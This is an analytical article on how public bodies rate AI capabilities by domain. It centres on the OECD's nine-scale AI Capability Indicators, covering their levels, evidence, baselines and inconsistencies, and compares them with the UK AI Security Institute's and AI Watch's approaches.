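# Rating AI Capabilities Across Several Domains Without a Single Score

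## What a multi-domain capability rating is and who publishes one

A multi-domain capability rating grades artificial intelligence (AI) separately in each of several broad areas of ability, such as language, vision or the handling of objects. Public bodies make such ratings because AI's abilities are very uneven. For example, a program that drafts good letters in thirty languages may be unable to pick up an object. The best-known example of such a rating is the AI Capability Indicators, published in June 2025 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation that gathers statistics, advises its member countries on policy and runs PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds. The indicators consist of nine scales, each running from 1, for problems that AI solved long ago, to 5, for AI that can reproduce every aspect of the human ability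 in question.

The table shows where the OECD's experts placed AI on each scale. The ratings and most of the examples come from the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*. They describe the state of the art in November 2024, not today.

| Domain | Level | What AI at that level can do | Systems that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Gets meaning right across many subjects and languages, with some reasoning | GPT-4o and similar models |
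| Social interaction | 2 | Picks up basic signals and tone of voice, recalls past encounters, adapts slightly | GPT-4o; Sony's robot dog AIBO |
| Problem solving | 2 | Solves technical problems already put in the terms of their field | Planning programs, model checkers |
| Creativity | 3 | Produces valuable, novel and surprising results | Google's AlphaZero |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Monitors its own understanding; makes informed guesses on partly familiar matters | GPT-4o and similar models |
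| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Extracts meaning from huge datasets and generalises, but does not learn in real time | GPT-4o and similar models |
| Vision | 3 | Copes with some change in lighting and appearance; does several subtasks | Vision systems of advanced self-driving cars |
| Manipulation | 2 | Handles varied shapes and some pliable materials in controlled settings | Factory robot arms |
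| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Carries out short, well-defined tasks in partly known surroundings | Delivery robots, industrial automation |

Large language models (LLMs), such as the GPT-4o model behind ChatGPT in 2024, learn from enormous quantities of text and produce new text. Planning programs and model checkers, which test whether a design meets its specification, belong to symbolic AI, an older tradition that uses explicit rules and logic. The game-playing program AlphaZero found efficient and unexpected strategies for chess and shogi.

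The level numbers mean little without their descriptions. On the OECD's manipulation scale, a level 1 robot moves cereal boxes from fixed positions into cases. A level 2 robot can pick toy blocks off a table and put them in a storage container, even if the blocks lie anywhere within a certain area and there are small obstacles, but it has trouble with slippery or elastic objects and with anything sudden. A level 3 robot can set a table for a meal, picking out the right objects among distractions, coping with shiny surfaces and working to a moderate time limit. Level 5 includes helping a person to dress.

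On the language scale, a level 2 system produces grammatical sentences but draws its knowledge from a single body of text and has only basic powers of analysis. Apple's Siri was at the low end of this level. A level 3 system reliably gets the meaning right, draws on many bodies of text and can do tasks such as scoring essays. The experts found LLMs to be on the threshold between the two levels. The models reasoned poorly, could not learn as they went along and tended to hallucinate, producing false statements as fluently as true ones. The experts rated them level 3 because they met most of its description.

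### The terms

Each row of the table is a domain, a broad area of ability that the experts rate separately. The OECD took its domains from human psychology. Many economists rate AI on work tasks instead, but a modern economy has thousands or tens of thousands of distinct tasks, and most of them draw on several abilities at once, so a list of tasks would be little help to a minister who wants to know what has changed.

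The steps from 1 to 5 are levels. Each number is only a label for its level descriptor, the written account of what AI can do at that level. A rating is the level AI has reached in one domain at a stated date, such as level 2 in manipulation in November 2024. The nine ratings listed side by side form a capability profile, here 3, 2, 2, 3, 2, 3, 3, 2, 2.

The rating in each domain goes to the best kind of system in that domain, so the table as a whole doesn't describe any single machine that existed. The 3 in creativity is based on AlphaZero, while LLMs were typically at 2. The 2 in problem solving comes from symbolic programs, while LLMs were nearer to 1 in the kinds of problem they could handle. At least four of the nine ratings would be wrong for ChatGPT. Two systems with the same rating may also have little in common. GPT-4o and AIBO were both rated 2 in social interaction. GPT-4o got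 that rating for its strong memory of past exchanges, despite having no body. AIBO got it for having a body and some perception of the people around it, though it is much worse at solving social problems.

The scales are ordinal, so they give the order of the steps but not the distance between them. Setting a table is harder for a robot than boxing toy blocks, and unloading a dishwasher (level 4) is harder still, but the descriptors don't establish that those two steps are equal in size. A 3 in one domain also doesn't match a 3 in another. Hallucination, for example, is relevant to several scales. It disappears only at level 5 on the knowledge scale, but the ability to evaluate one's own knowledge critically appears at level 3 on the scale for metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. The OECD attributes the difference to differing expectations of how hard the problem would be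 to fix, and says it may have to harmonise the scales in future versions.

Every rating came out as a 2 or a 3 because of how the experts built the scales. They put the steps AI had already taken at the lower levels and the remaining steps at the upper ones, and the OECD acknowledges that this produced the narrow spread. The matching 3s for vision and creativity are therefore weak evidence that AI had come equally far in both.

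A composite score is one number calculated from the ratings in several domains. The simplest would be an average, here 22 divided by 9, or about 2.4. The OECD publishes no such figure for AI. An average assumes that the steps between levels are equal, which an ordinal scale does not establish. It would also stay at 2.4 if manipulation rose to 3 while language fell to 2, although a warehouse manager or translator would notice the change. The OECD does use a composite framework to measure countries. The OECD.AI Index, presented in a technical paper (OECD, 2026), covers their national AI capabilities and their progress in carrying out the OECD's recommendation on AI.

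A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks with a fixed way of scoring. A benchmark score reports how one system did on one test, while a rating is a judgement that may rest on many tests or, where no good test exists, on expert opinion. The table contains no benchmark scores, although they supply much of the evidence behind it.

### How the OECD came to the indicators

The OECD's approach responds to criticism of how economists had been measuring automation. In the best-known study, first circulated in 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had AI researchers label 70 occupations as automatable or not, and used a statistical model to extend the result to about 700. Révai, Staneva and Baret, three OECD analysts, list the weaknesses of this kind of work in the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021). The experts worked from one-line task descriptions that gave little indication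 of how difficult the tasks were. They had to judge whole jobs, which mix things that computers can and cannot do. They also needed to know about both AI and job design, and no expert has both kinds of knowledge.

In 2016 the OECD's Centre for Educational Research and Innovation ran a narrower assessment using the Survey of Adult Skills, the OECD's test of literacy, numeracy and problem solving with computers. It asked a group of computer scientists to rate whether the technology of the day could answer each question. The OECD already knew how adults had done on the same questions, so it could place computers and people on one scale. The OECD's *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* reported in 2017 that most workers used these skills every day, but only 13% used them daily at a level clearly above that of computers.

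This method is precise because a test question leaves a rater far less to imagine than a phrase like "supervises staff". But the pilot also showed that engineers can often train a computer to pass one particular item without giving it the general skill, which is known as overfitting. An item may also test different things in people and in machines. A question about how many objects are in a picture tests counting in a person, but for a machine the hard part is seeing the objects. The biggest limitation was narrow coverage. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education, wrote in 2021 that information-processing skills were only a small part of what humans can do.

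The Centre had already launched the AI and the Future of Skills project in 2019. The project had a six-year plan and later received a grant from the German labour ministry. Its two guiding questions are which human abilities AI and robots will still lack in the coming decades, and what schools and training courses would have to teach so that most people have at least some work skills that the machines lack. Schleicher described the goal as a "PISA for AI".

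The OECD team took some years to settle on a method. Psychologists and computer scientists met online in October 2020 to compare lists of human skills and the tests for them. In 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, a group of experts went through the literacy and numeracy questions again. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?*, published in 2023, reported their judgement that AI could potentially outperform 90% of adults in literacy and between 57% and 88% in numeracy. *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* describes a wider trial of three sources of evidence: school tests in reading, mathematics and science; the practical examinations that certify workers for an occupation; and direct evaluations of AI systems. The team then decided to develop a scale for each capability that could draw on several kinds of evidence.

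More than fifty outside experts wrote or reviewed the scales, which the OECD released on 3 June 2025. The original timetable had planned a first full assessment for 2022 and 2023, and AI changed quickly during the delay. The OECD called the release a beta version and asked AI researchers and policy makers for corrections. It said a first full version would require their feedback and a systematic way of updating the ratings. In a later technical report, the OECD explained the methods behind all nine scales, responded to early comments from computer scientists and officials, and included a draft indicator of consciousness that it had left out of the release.

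### Why benchmark scores were not enough

The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* lists four qualities the organisation wanted its indicators to have. They should be understandable, describing AI's strengths and limits in plain terms; policy relevant, bearing on decisions about education, employment and the economy; comprehensive, covering all the critical capabilities; and responsive, keeping up with progress through systematic updates.

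Benchmark scores were the obvious alternative, and computer scientists publish many of them, but the OECD objects that hardly anyone can interpret them. *From PISA to AI*, an OECD post about the release, gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which scored 0.893 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Even if that score is accurate, an education minister can't learn from it whether AI could manage a classroom of rowdy children. According to the OECD, even AI researchers are unsure how such results relate to what a system can do in real situations.

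Benchmarks also cover AI capabilities unevenly. Language and vision have had them for decades, but social interaction and creativity have few formal tests, and the upper levels of many scales often have no adequate ones. Benchmarks alone would therefore give the clearest account of AI in the domains where computer scientists have done the most work.

The OECD also argues that rapid progress can quickly overtake a framework based on benchmarks with no human comparison. Human abilities are relatively fixed, so a scale that ends at full human performance should stay informative until AI surpasses it. This argument holds for level 5 but is less convincing for the lower levels, which mark what AI researchers found hard in 2024 and can become outdated as quickly as a test.

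The experts settled the ratings in November 2024, but the OECD did not publish them until seven months later. By then companies had released more advanced "reasoning" models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Those models had to wait for the next edition, which the OECD planned for early 2026. Two of the four qualities conflict here, because using nine scales and fifty experts gives good coverage but makes revision slow. The indicators do not replace benchmarks, and the OECD has set up an online repository where researchers can submit new ones as evidence for later ratings.

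### What the ratings are for

The simplest use of these ratings is to inform the public, and the OECD has an online tool where anyone can read its scales level by level. Hallucination is spread across several scales, which the OECD considers somewhat helpful for this purpose because it reminds people that hallucination is one of many obstacles to human-level performance.

The OECD's project exists to anticipate AI's effects on work and education. When it released the indicators, the OECD gave a rule of thumb that AI would soon affect jobs with tasks at levels 2 and 3, such as summarising information, while jobs that need level 4, such as work in unknown environments, were unlikely to be affected much by the systems of the time. Beta ratings are a weak basis for this rule, which goes out of date when they do. In 2026 the OECD developed the idea into a measure of each occupation's exposure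 to AI, looking five to ten years ahead. The measure uses the capability gap, the number of levels by which AI falls short of what a job requires. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* cautions that real effects will also depend on adoption, regulation, organisational change and social choices. For schools, the ratings are relevant to which teaching tasks AI might change and which abilities pupils should keep learning even when a machine has them.

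The OECD also wants ratings that help governments plan for more than one possible future. Révai and colleagues wrote in 2021 that understanding AI's impact could give governments a basis for "realistic scenarios" of how jobs and the demand for skills will change. Level descriptors let a planner ask, for example, what a country would need if AI reached level 4 in manipulation but stayed at level 3 in language. For 2026, the OECD planned to have expert groups study research plans in the field and identify which missing capabilities were close to a breakthrough. It has also turned to scenario reports.

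The OECD also wants officials to be able to check companies' claims about AI for themselves. Some technology leaders say that artificial general intelligence (AGI), commonly understood as AI that matches the full range of human cognitive and social abilities, is close. Others in the industry distrust the evidence, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has dismissed many claims about capability as "benchmark hacking". The OECD suggests level 5 on all nine scales as a possible mark of human-level general intelligence. It considers this easier to apply than Google DeepMind researchers' definition of superhuman AGI as a system that outperforms every human at every task. Under the OECD's test, a company that announced human-level AI would have to explain why robots still cannot help a patient to dress. The check is only partly independent, because the OECD reviews and interprets evidence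 that others have produced and does not yet run its own tests. It planned a first workshop on new tests for 2026, with development to begin in 2027.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on general-purpose AI models with what it calls high-impact capabilities, and the European Commission has to determine which models those are. Its studies have considered combining ratings from several domains as one way of doing so. The OECD cites the Act as a reason for having indicators, since the Act requires regular monitoring of AI, but does not propose its own levels as legal thresholds. They would not work for this purpose unchanged, because classifying a model in law requires a yes or no for that model, while the OECD's profile contains nine levels, each describing the best system of its kind. A regulator would have to rate models one at a time and would then need a rule for turning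 several levels into a single decision.

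## Choosing the domains and defining the levels

Anyone who rates AI domain by domain first has to decide what the domains are and what the numbers mean. Public bodies have chosen domains in at least three ways. The OECD started with human abilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers skills that bear on national security and public safety, such as hacking and laboratory biology. Around 2020, the European Commission's AI Watch, which monitored AI for the EU, started with technologies that engineers were already building, such as machine translation.

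### Human abilities

The OECD uses "ability" for people and "capability" for AI, and it based its nine domains on human abilities. The list therefore includes manipulation and social interaction, regardless of how good AI is at them. A list based on what AI had achieved by 2024 would have covered language in detail and included very little about tasks such as helping a patient dress. Starting from human abilities also gives the domains names that ministers already understand.

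The drawback is that the domains overlap, because people use their abilities together. According to the OECD, full human social interaction involves language, problem solving and a body. Robotic intelligence involves perception, movement, language, social interaction and several forms of problem solving. A breakthrough in language could therefore raise three or four ratings at once, and anyone counting the rises would count one advance several times. The OECD says it still has to manage this overlap. It also wants to add capabilities and account for multi-agent systems, in which several AI programs work together. Such systems have no obvious place in psychology's lists of individual abilities.

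Categories based on human abilities can also miss an important skill. Finding security flaws in software draws on language, knowledge and problem solving, and AI could become very good at it without any of the nine ratings changing.

The published OECD profile has nine indicators. The OECD also drafted a consciousness scale but left it out of the release. The EU's digital skills website nevertheless lists ten indicators, including consciousness, in its summary of the OECD report.

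The draft consciousness scale is a useful test of the OECD's method. Consciousness is as much a part of human psychology as memory is, so it would be on the list if human psychology determined the domains. But it fits badly with the other nine, whose descriptors mostly concern what a system can do. An observer can check whether a robot has set a table. Whether a system has experiences is harder to check, because a program trained on human writing can describe feelings fluently whether or not it has any. A consciousness rating would also add little to a comparison between AI and jobs, because employers need the work done and rarely care what doing it feels like. The best argument for including consciousness is that governments ought to know if an AI system could suffer. That is a good moral reason to study the question, but it has little to do with forecasting the demand for skills.

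### Security-relevant skills

The UK institute, which the government set up in 2023, has a narrower job. It has tested more than 30 advanced systems, mainly LLMs, and reports on cyber capabilities, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards and societal impacts. Autonomy here means carrying out simplified versions of AI research or of the steps a model would need to copy itself to other computers. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the findings feed into the institute's daily dealings with AI companies and national security partners, which explains why it chose these domains.

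Some of these domains are not AI capabilities. Safeguards are the defences that a company builds around a model, and the institute measures them by how long an expert needs to get past them. Societal impacts include facts about people, such as the finding that over a third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support or social interaction. A government worried about misuse needs all of this information, but it can't treat the six domains as a capability profile.

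Testing a narrow skill can reveal details that a single level for problem solving would miss. For example, the UK AI Security Institute tested models on designing plasmids, small circles of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. The models could find the right DNA sequences in online databases even when the instructions didn't name them, but they struggled to put the sequences together in the correct order.

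The institute's list doesn't cover most of ordinary life. It has nothing on robots that handle objects, and an education ministry could not use it to plan a curriculum. It is also harder for outsiders to check, because the institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse and doesn't name the models or companies behind its results. The OECD's descriptors are vaguer, but anyone can read and challenge them.

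### Technologies

The AI Watch study dates from 2020, before ChatGPT, and is now mainly of historical interest. Its researchers judged how close individual technologies, such as machine translation, speech recognition, self-driving cars and home-cleaning robots, were to everyday use. They plotted this readiness against generality, the range of situations a technology could handle. Narrow versions tended to be ready, while general ones were not. For example, robots that vacuum floors were already on sale, but a robot that could clean a whole house was still a research problem.

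This division suits an industry ministry, because companies and funding programmes tend to be organised by technology. It also shows the gap between a good laboratory result and a working product, which the OECD's scales address only indirectly. But it relies on engineers continuing to build the technologies separately. Within a few years a single LLM could translate, write software and act as an assistant, so a list with one entry per kind of program no longer matched what companies were selling.

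An example shows how the approaches differ. Suppose a novice photographs a failed laboratory experiment and an AI model explains what went wrong. The UK AI Security Institute tests this ability. Models first beat human experts on its test in mid-2025, and the institute treats the result as a warning that advice once confined to trained scientists is becoming widely available. On the OECD's scales, the same task involves some vision, some knowledge and some problem solving, and success might not change any rating. The AI Watch researchers would have had to decide whether to classify the system as image recognition, an expert system or a virtual assistant.

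### How the OECD fixed its levels

On each OECD scale, level 1 covers solved problems, such as retrieving pages with Google Search, and level 5 is full human equivalence. To define the levels in between, the experts looked for differences in kind. In manipulation, for example, a robot arm that packs boxes twice as fast as the previous model stays at level 1. It reaches level 2 when it can handle boxes that are not exactly in their expected positions.

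Most of the scales combine several dimensions. The language scale has six: command of meaning and style, the ability to handle both speech and text, the number of languages, access to knowledge, reasoning, and learning. The social interaction scale has seven. The description of each level had to cover how far a system should have progressed on all the dimensions together.

The creativity scale, by computer scientists Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi, shows how this works from the lowest level to the highest. Human creativity has a hundred or more definitions, so they drew on two established frameworks from research on it. The table paraphrases the full scale from the OECD's report.

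| Level | What AI does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imitates human work well enough to be useful, as a cover band does | Swapping an ingredient in a recipe sensibly; writing a simple tune in a set metre and style |
| 2 | Makes things that are useful and also new, by exploring what the task allows | Painting a current head of state in the manner of the Dutch masters; mixing science fiction with historical fiction in a short story |
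| 3 | Makes things that are useful, new and surprising; carries skills over to new tasks and joins ideas from different fields | Winning a video game by an unexpected strategy; arguing a point successfully in a political debate |
| 4 | Refines its work by repeated attempts and adapts it to the setting; about as creative as the general population | Giving a wedding speech that is funny, personal and fitting; writing to a newspaper about a nation's mood after a sad event |
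| 5 | Decides for itself what to make and when, criticises its own work and changes the field, on a par with world-class creators | Designing a style that dominates the fashion market; writing an autobiography that becomes an international bestseller |

Levels 1 to 3 are about the product, and each adds one quality to the last. From level 4 the authors are interested in how the system works and whether it can judge what it has made, and at level 5 they add its motives. So the scale changes subject partway up. AlphaZero, which the experts put at level 3, can't write a wedding speech. LLMs can, and people were already asking ChatGPT for wedding speeches when the experts placed LLMs at level 2. A passable speech doesn't establish that the system judged the occasion and revised its work to suit, which is what level 4 requires. The examples help a reader picture a level, but they can't settle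 a rating by themselves. (The autobiography at level 5 also presupposes that the author has had a life.)

### Years of experience and readiness for use

The UK AI Security Institute ties its cyber grades to people. It sorts tasks by the skill and experience a human would need to complete them, in four grades:

- Technical non-expert: little or no knowledge of cybersecurity but some technical background, such as a data analyst.
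- Apprentice: one to three years of professional experience, or the equivalent in an opportunistic criminal.
- Practitioner: three to ten years, or a specialist in one area such as writing ransomware.
- Expert: at least ten years and deep knowledge of both attack and defence.

The report defines apprentice-level tasks inconsistently. They require less than a year of experience in its summary, but one to three years in its glossary.

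The institute grades tasks rather than AI models, and reports how often models succeed at each grade. In late 2023 they completed fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks. By late 2025 the best models averaged 50%, and the institute had tested the first model able to complete even one expert-level task. These success rates tell an official more than a single level would, and the official is likely to have some idea what an apprentice can do.

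Human experience measures how long people take to learn something, but machines learn differently, so these grades may not match what is difficult for a model. A task may need someone with ten years' experience because it draws on many obscure facts, which an LLM may have picked up in training. The institute's own results are consistent with this, since models began to complete some expert tasks while still failing half of the apprentice ones. They don't prove it, because each grade contains easy and hard tasks, and a few of the expert ones may have been easy.

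The institute also grades tasks by how long they would take a human expert. In late 2023 the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time at software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they succeeded more than 40% of the time. In cyber, the length of the tasks that models could complete in half of their attempts was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that it was doubling every few months. The advantage of measuring in hours is that two hours is twice one hour, whereas nobody can say how much harder a practitioner's task is than an apprentice's.

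AI Watch borrowed its grades from engineering, using the technology readiness levels that NASA developed. These run from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, through demonstrations in the laboratory and then in realistic conditions, to 9, where a system has proved itself in actual operation. They measure how ready a system is for use, and a less capable system can be more ready. Software that reads postcodes is at level 1 on the OECD's vision scale, because it does one task under tightly controlled conditions. But it does that task almost perfectly, and post offices have used it for decades, so it would get a 9 for readiness. An experimental system with much broader vision would be higher on the OECD scale and lower on readiness. A government that wants to know what will affect jobs next year probably needs both ratings.

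### Why every rating is a 2 or a 3

The first ratings fall in a narrow range largely because of these anchors. Any field with recent progress has passed level 1, and the OECD explains that levels 4 and 5 generally describe tasks that are still difficult for AI to do consistently and reliably. The experts found a few vision systems with some level 4 capabilities, but these were not reliable enough to count.

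The difference between a 2 and a 3 therefore depends partly on how finely the scale divides past progress. The vision scale has one level for systems that tolerate some change in lighting and camera position, and another for systems that handle several types of image and more than one subtask. If these were a single level, vision would have been rated 2 even though the systems' abilities were the same.

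The clustering of ratings at levels 2 and 3 may be temporary. If the OECD keeps its descriptors fixed, ratings can rise to 4 and 5 at different speeds, and the profile will spread out. But if it redefines the levels at each revision so that the latest systems fall in the middle, ratings will stay at 2 and 3 even as AI improves.

### Which humans AI has to match

The OECD admits that its scales are inconsistent about the human baseline, with some comparing AI to average performance and others to expert performance. In its full scales, the baseline for level 5 varies widely between domains. In vision, AI has to see as well as people do, which any sighted adult manages. In manipulation, it has to match a skilled worker under strict time limits. In creativity, it is compared with the general population at level 4 and with world-class creators at level 5. In problem solving, it has to handle complex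 problems across science, law, education and medicine, and hardly anyone has professional knowledge of all four.

The OECD defines level 5 as equivalence with humans, but on two of the scales no person would qualify for it. Level 5 in language includes learning any language on the fly from a small amount of data, and level 5 in social interaction includes an unlimited social memory. The OECD also suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could mark human-level general intelligence. Yet an AI system could talk, listen and get along with people as well as the most gifted human and still fall short on these two scales, while in vision it would only have to match ordinary human sight.

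The OECD says it will either make the baselines more consistent or deliberately use different ones. Different baselines can make sense. Nearly everyone can unload a dishwasher, so the average person is a fair comparison for that task, but comparing AI with the average person at diagnosing a rare disease would be pointless. Readers need to be told each scale's comparison group.

A more ambitious fix would tie each level to a share of the population, so that level 4 might mean tasks that one adult in ten can do. That would require test results from large, representative groups of people. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills provides them for literacy and numeracy, but nothing comparable exists for most of the nine domains.

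The UK AI Security Institute avoids part of the problem by measuring its baseline. People with PhDs in relevant subjects, or equivalent professionals, answered the same open-ended questions as the models and scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The headline that AI beats PhD-level experts means only that models outscored these experts on these questions, which were hard enough that the experts got fewer than half of the marks.

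### One weakness at several heights

Hallucination is the clearest example of scales that don't line up. Solving it is at level 5 on the knowledge scale, while critically evaluating one's own knowledge is at level 3 on the metacognition scale. On the language scale, the OECD puts critical thinking at level 5.

Suppose a company released a model that reliably recognised when it didn't know something. This would be strong evidence for moving from 2 to 3 on the metacognition scale. The model would stay at 3 on the knowledge scale, because level 4 requires learning through interaction with the world. LLMs might well go up on problem solving, since the experts said hallucination made them too brittle for level 3. A policymaker would see a large advance, a small one or none, depending on the scale.

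The apparent contradiction arises partly because different people wrote the scales. The cognitive scientist Christian Lebiere wrote the one for knowledge, José Hernández-Orallo and Kexin-Jiang Chen the one for metacognition, and a third team the one for language. The descriptors may also be less contradictory than they look, since a system could begin to evaluate its knowledge critically at level 3 and stop making false statements entirely only much later. Better wording would fix the problem if that is what the writers meant, but not if they disagreed about how hard hallucination is to eliminate. In that case, the levels will keep reflecting different forecasts.

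The metacognition scale also differs from the others in a more basic way, because it grades the demands of tasks and its descriptions avoid referring to either AI or humans. Its example for level 1 is a robot that has to cook a vichyssoise for lactose-intolerant guests and tell the user how long it will take. On the robotic intelligence scale, a cooking robot that chooses ingredients according to what is available is at level 4. Both placements are defensible, because the metacognition scale measures only how much self-assessment the task needs, not how hard the cooking is. At its level 5, an assistant has to find a computer file whose name refers to an eclipse "or similar" and email it to someone called Jason. This is far easier for a computer than making soup, but the assistant has to decide what counts as similar and whether it is able to send the file. Readers who compare examples across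 scales without knowing this are likely to draw the wrong conclusions.

### Abilities beyond the human range

Because the scales end at full human equivalence, an AI that reached level 5 in vision would keep the same rating however much it improved. The limit also affects the lower levels, where the OECD notes that AI is often superhuman because it does solved tasks faster and more accurately than people do. Planning programs, for example, outperform any human at logistics but were rated 2 in problem solving. A low rating would therefore mislead an employer deciding whether to automate a part of a job that AI already does better than people.

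The OECD distinguishes two ways AI can exceed humans. Quantitatively superhuman AI does what people do, but faster, more accurately or with more data. Qualitatively superhuman AI does things beyond human abilities, as people have long done with microscopes and power tools. The OECD has not yet written levels for the qualitative kind, but says future versions of the scales may include it.

Levels for abilities that no human has will be difficult to write. Experts could write the existing upper levels before any machine reached them because those levels describe things that people already do. It is also doubtful that a non-human ability belongs at a level 6. A camera that sees infrared light has a form of vision that humans lack, but it may be very bad at recognising a face in shadow. Placing it above level 5 would imply that it could do everything the lower levels describe. A separate list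 of non-human capabilities in each domain would probably describe it better.

Comparison with a measured human baseline works well for quantitative superhuman ability, up to a point. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best models did almost 90% better than human experts at diagnosing problems with laboratory experiments. The experts scored 44%, so the models must have scored a little over 80%. But the test has a ceiling, since even a perfect score would be only about 127% better than the experts' score. Task length has no such maximum, since a task may take an expert a year or ten years, but it works only for tasks that a human could eventually finish. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI has a superhuman level, but it gives every system that outperforms all humans the same label.

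Another solution is to stop using people as the end point of the scale. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), the paper behind the Annotated Demand Levels method, grades how much of each ability a task demands. Its scales start at zero, for no demand, and have no upper limit. The researchers intended them as ratio scales, like those for length or weight, on which a 4 is twice a 2.

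The version they published still stops at 5 because, they say, both people and LLMs find it hard to make finer distinctions when applying a single set of criteria. They also point out that researchers commonly treat ordinal scales with five or more steps as if the steps were equal, though this convention doesn't make them equal. But a 6 on such a scale would at least clearly mean that a task demands more than a 5, whether or not any person could do it. Testers would still have to write tasks at that level and find a way to mark the answers.

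## Deciding which level AI has reached

Once the experts had written the level descriptors, they had to decide which ones AI already met. The ideal evidence would be a formal test that gave comparable results for people and machines. The OECD says such tests don't yet exist for many areas, so the experts used whatever evidence they could find and filled the gaps with their own judgement. They then looked for the highest level on each scale at which AI performed robustly and reliably. Finally, 25 outside researchers reviewed the work.

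### Collecting the evidence

Formal tests, competitions and studies of single systems all counted as evidence. The table shows how much the mix varied between scales, based on the OECD's account of each one.

| Domain | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Language | Benchmarks for about half of the roughly 40 types of task into which researchers divide the field |
| Social interaction | Analyses of well-known systems on seven dimensions; few benchmarks |
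| Problem solving | Five to ten benchmarks for each level, with human tests that researchers could adapt |
| Creativity | Examples of systems; no comprehensive benchmark exists |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | Three benchmarks, with an estimate of how much self-assessment each question needs |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | Analysis of how engineers designed the systems |
| Vision | A sample of 120 applications; judgements on 32 component skills |
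| Manipulation | 11 benchmark tasks, with no thorough coverage of levels 4 and 5 |
| Robotic intelligence | Published research, workshops and interviews |

The project began with human tests, but they now play a small part. The OECD has occasionally used PISA and the Survey of Adult Skills to evaluate AI, but it values them mainly as models for new AI tests.

Even in language, where tests are plentiful, a benchmark's place on the scale can change. Researchers often make a test harder once systems do well on it, so a test that matched level 2 one year may match level 3 a few years later under the same name. Anyone updating the ratings has to check the contents of each test as well as the scores.

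The rating for knowledge, learning and memory is based on what a system's design makes possible. This works well for yes-or-no questions. For example, a model that stops learning when its training ends can't learn in real time, so no test is needed. Design is a poorer guide to matters of degree, such as how accurately a system generalises from what it has stored. The OECD describes measures that could settle such questions, but nobody has developed them yet.

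### Filling the gaps and finding the highest robust level

Experts judged whether existing tests were relevant and how to interpret the scores, and they made estimates where no good test existed. Most of the estimates concerned the upper levels, because the middle ones often have standard benchmarks. In manipulation, no benchmark covered level 4 thoroughly, so someone would have had to recognise a robot's ability at that level in another way.

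Vision is the best documented case. Its rating draws on a sample of 120 computer vision applications from a database of more than 600, favouring those that did their task fairly robustly. Half were at level 2, and many of the rest were at levels 1 and 3. Three were at level 4 and none at level 5. The rating also draws on judgements of 32 component skills, such as detecting objects and analysing motion, which came from the raters' own reading of the literature, a survey of computer scientists and the answers of ChatGPT. A third of the skills were at level 2, with a substantial number at levels 1 and 3 and a few at level 4 or below level 1.

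The published rating is 3, which is higher than the typical application and lower than the best three. The OECD was looking for the highest level with robust performance and decided that the level 4 systems weren't reliable enough. That decision is reasonable, but a reader couldn't reproduce it, because the OECD doesn't say how often a system has to succeed, or how many systems have to succeed, before a level counts as reached. The reason for discounting the best three applications also isn't obvious, since they came from a sample that the authors had chosen partly for robustness. ChatGPT's answers are the weakest of the sources, because a language model asked about the state of computer vision can only repeat or guess at what people have written about it.

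The metacognition rating involved a similar decision. The OECD's detailed account of that scale places models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at levels 2 to 3. The summary table gives only a 2, which is correct if performance at level 3 was not yet robust.

### Peer review

The review took place in late 2024, at about the time the experts were settling the ratings. The 25 reviewers came from AI, psychology and education, and the OECD counts them separately from the 32 experts who wrote the technical chapters. Some reviewers considered whether the whole framework was comprehensive, while others assessed single scales in their own fields. The OECD refined the indicators in response.

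A review of this kind is good at catching a badly worded level or a missing ability, but it can't show whether different experts would have given the same ratings. The OECD doesn't report testing this, which would require having a second group rate the same evidence without seeing the first group's answers and then comparing the results.

### Most aspects or all of them

A level descriptor covers several aspects of an ability, and AI rarely makes equal progress on all of them. The OECD gives two different rules for rating this uneven progress. In its *Overview of current AI capabilities*, a system must consistently and reliably have "most aspects" of the capability described at a level to be rated at that level. In *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, AI at a given level can simulate "all aspects" of the capability up to that level.

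A rating can depend on whether a system must meet most or all aspects of a level's description. Take a hypothetical assistant that talks to people through an animated face on a tablet. The social interaction scale has seven dimensions: embodiment, social memory, identity, communication, affective skills (handling emotion), social perception and social problem solving. Suppose the assistant meets the level 3 description on five of them but reaches only level 2 on embodiment and identity. Its rating is 3 if meeting most aspects is enough and 2 if it must meet all of them.

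Each rule combines seven numbers into one. Under "all aspects", the rating is the lowest of the seven. Under "most aspects", if "most" means at least four out of seven, the rating is the median, the middle number when all seven are put in order. The assistant's two weak aspects therefore don't affect its rating under "most aspects". If they fell to level 1, that rating would stay the same, but the rating under "all aspects" would drop to 1. The OECD doesn't define "most". If it meant six out of seven, the assistant would get a 2 under either rule.

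In practice the experts seem to have applied the "most aspects" rule to individual systems. They rated GPT-4o at level 2 in social interaction, while noting that it had no body and no sense of identity. The descriptor for level 1 on that scale includes basic movements and a fixed identity, so GPT-4o would not have reached level 1 if the experts had required "all aspects".

The language rating also depends on "most aspects". One of the three weaknesses that left LLMs at the threshold of level 3, their inability to learn continuously, isn't relevant to that level. The only learning in the level 3 descriptor is fine-tuning (further training after the main training run), and LLMs could already be fine-tuned. Continuous learning belongs to levels 4 and 5. The case for a 3 was therefore somewhat stronger than the OECD's explanation suggests.

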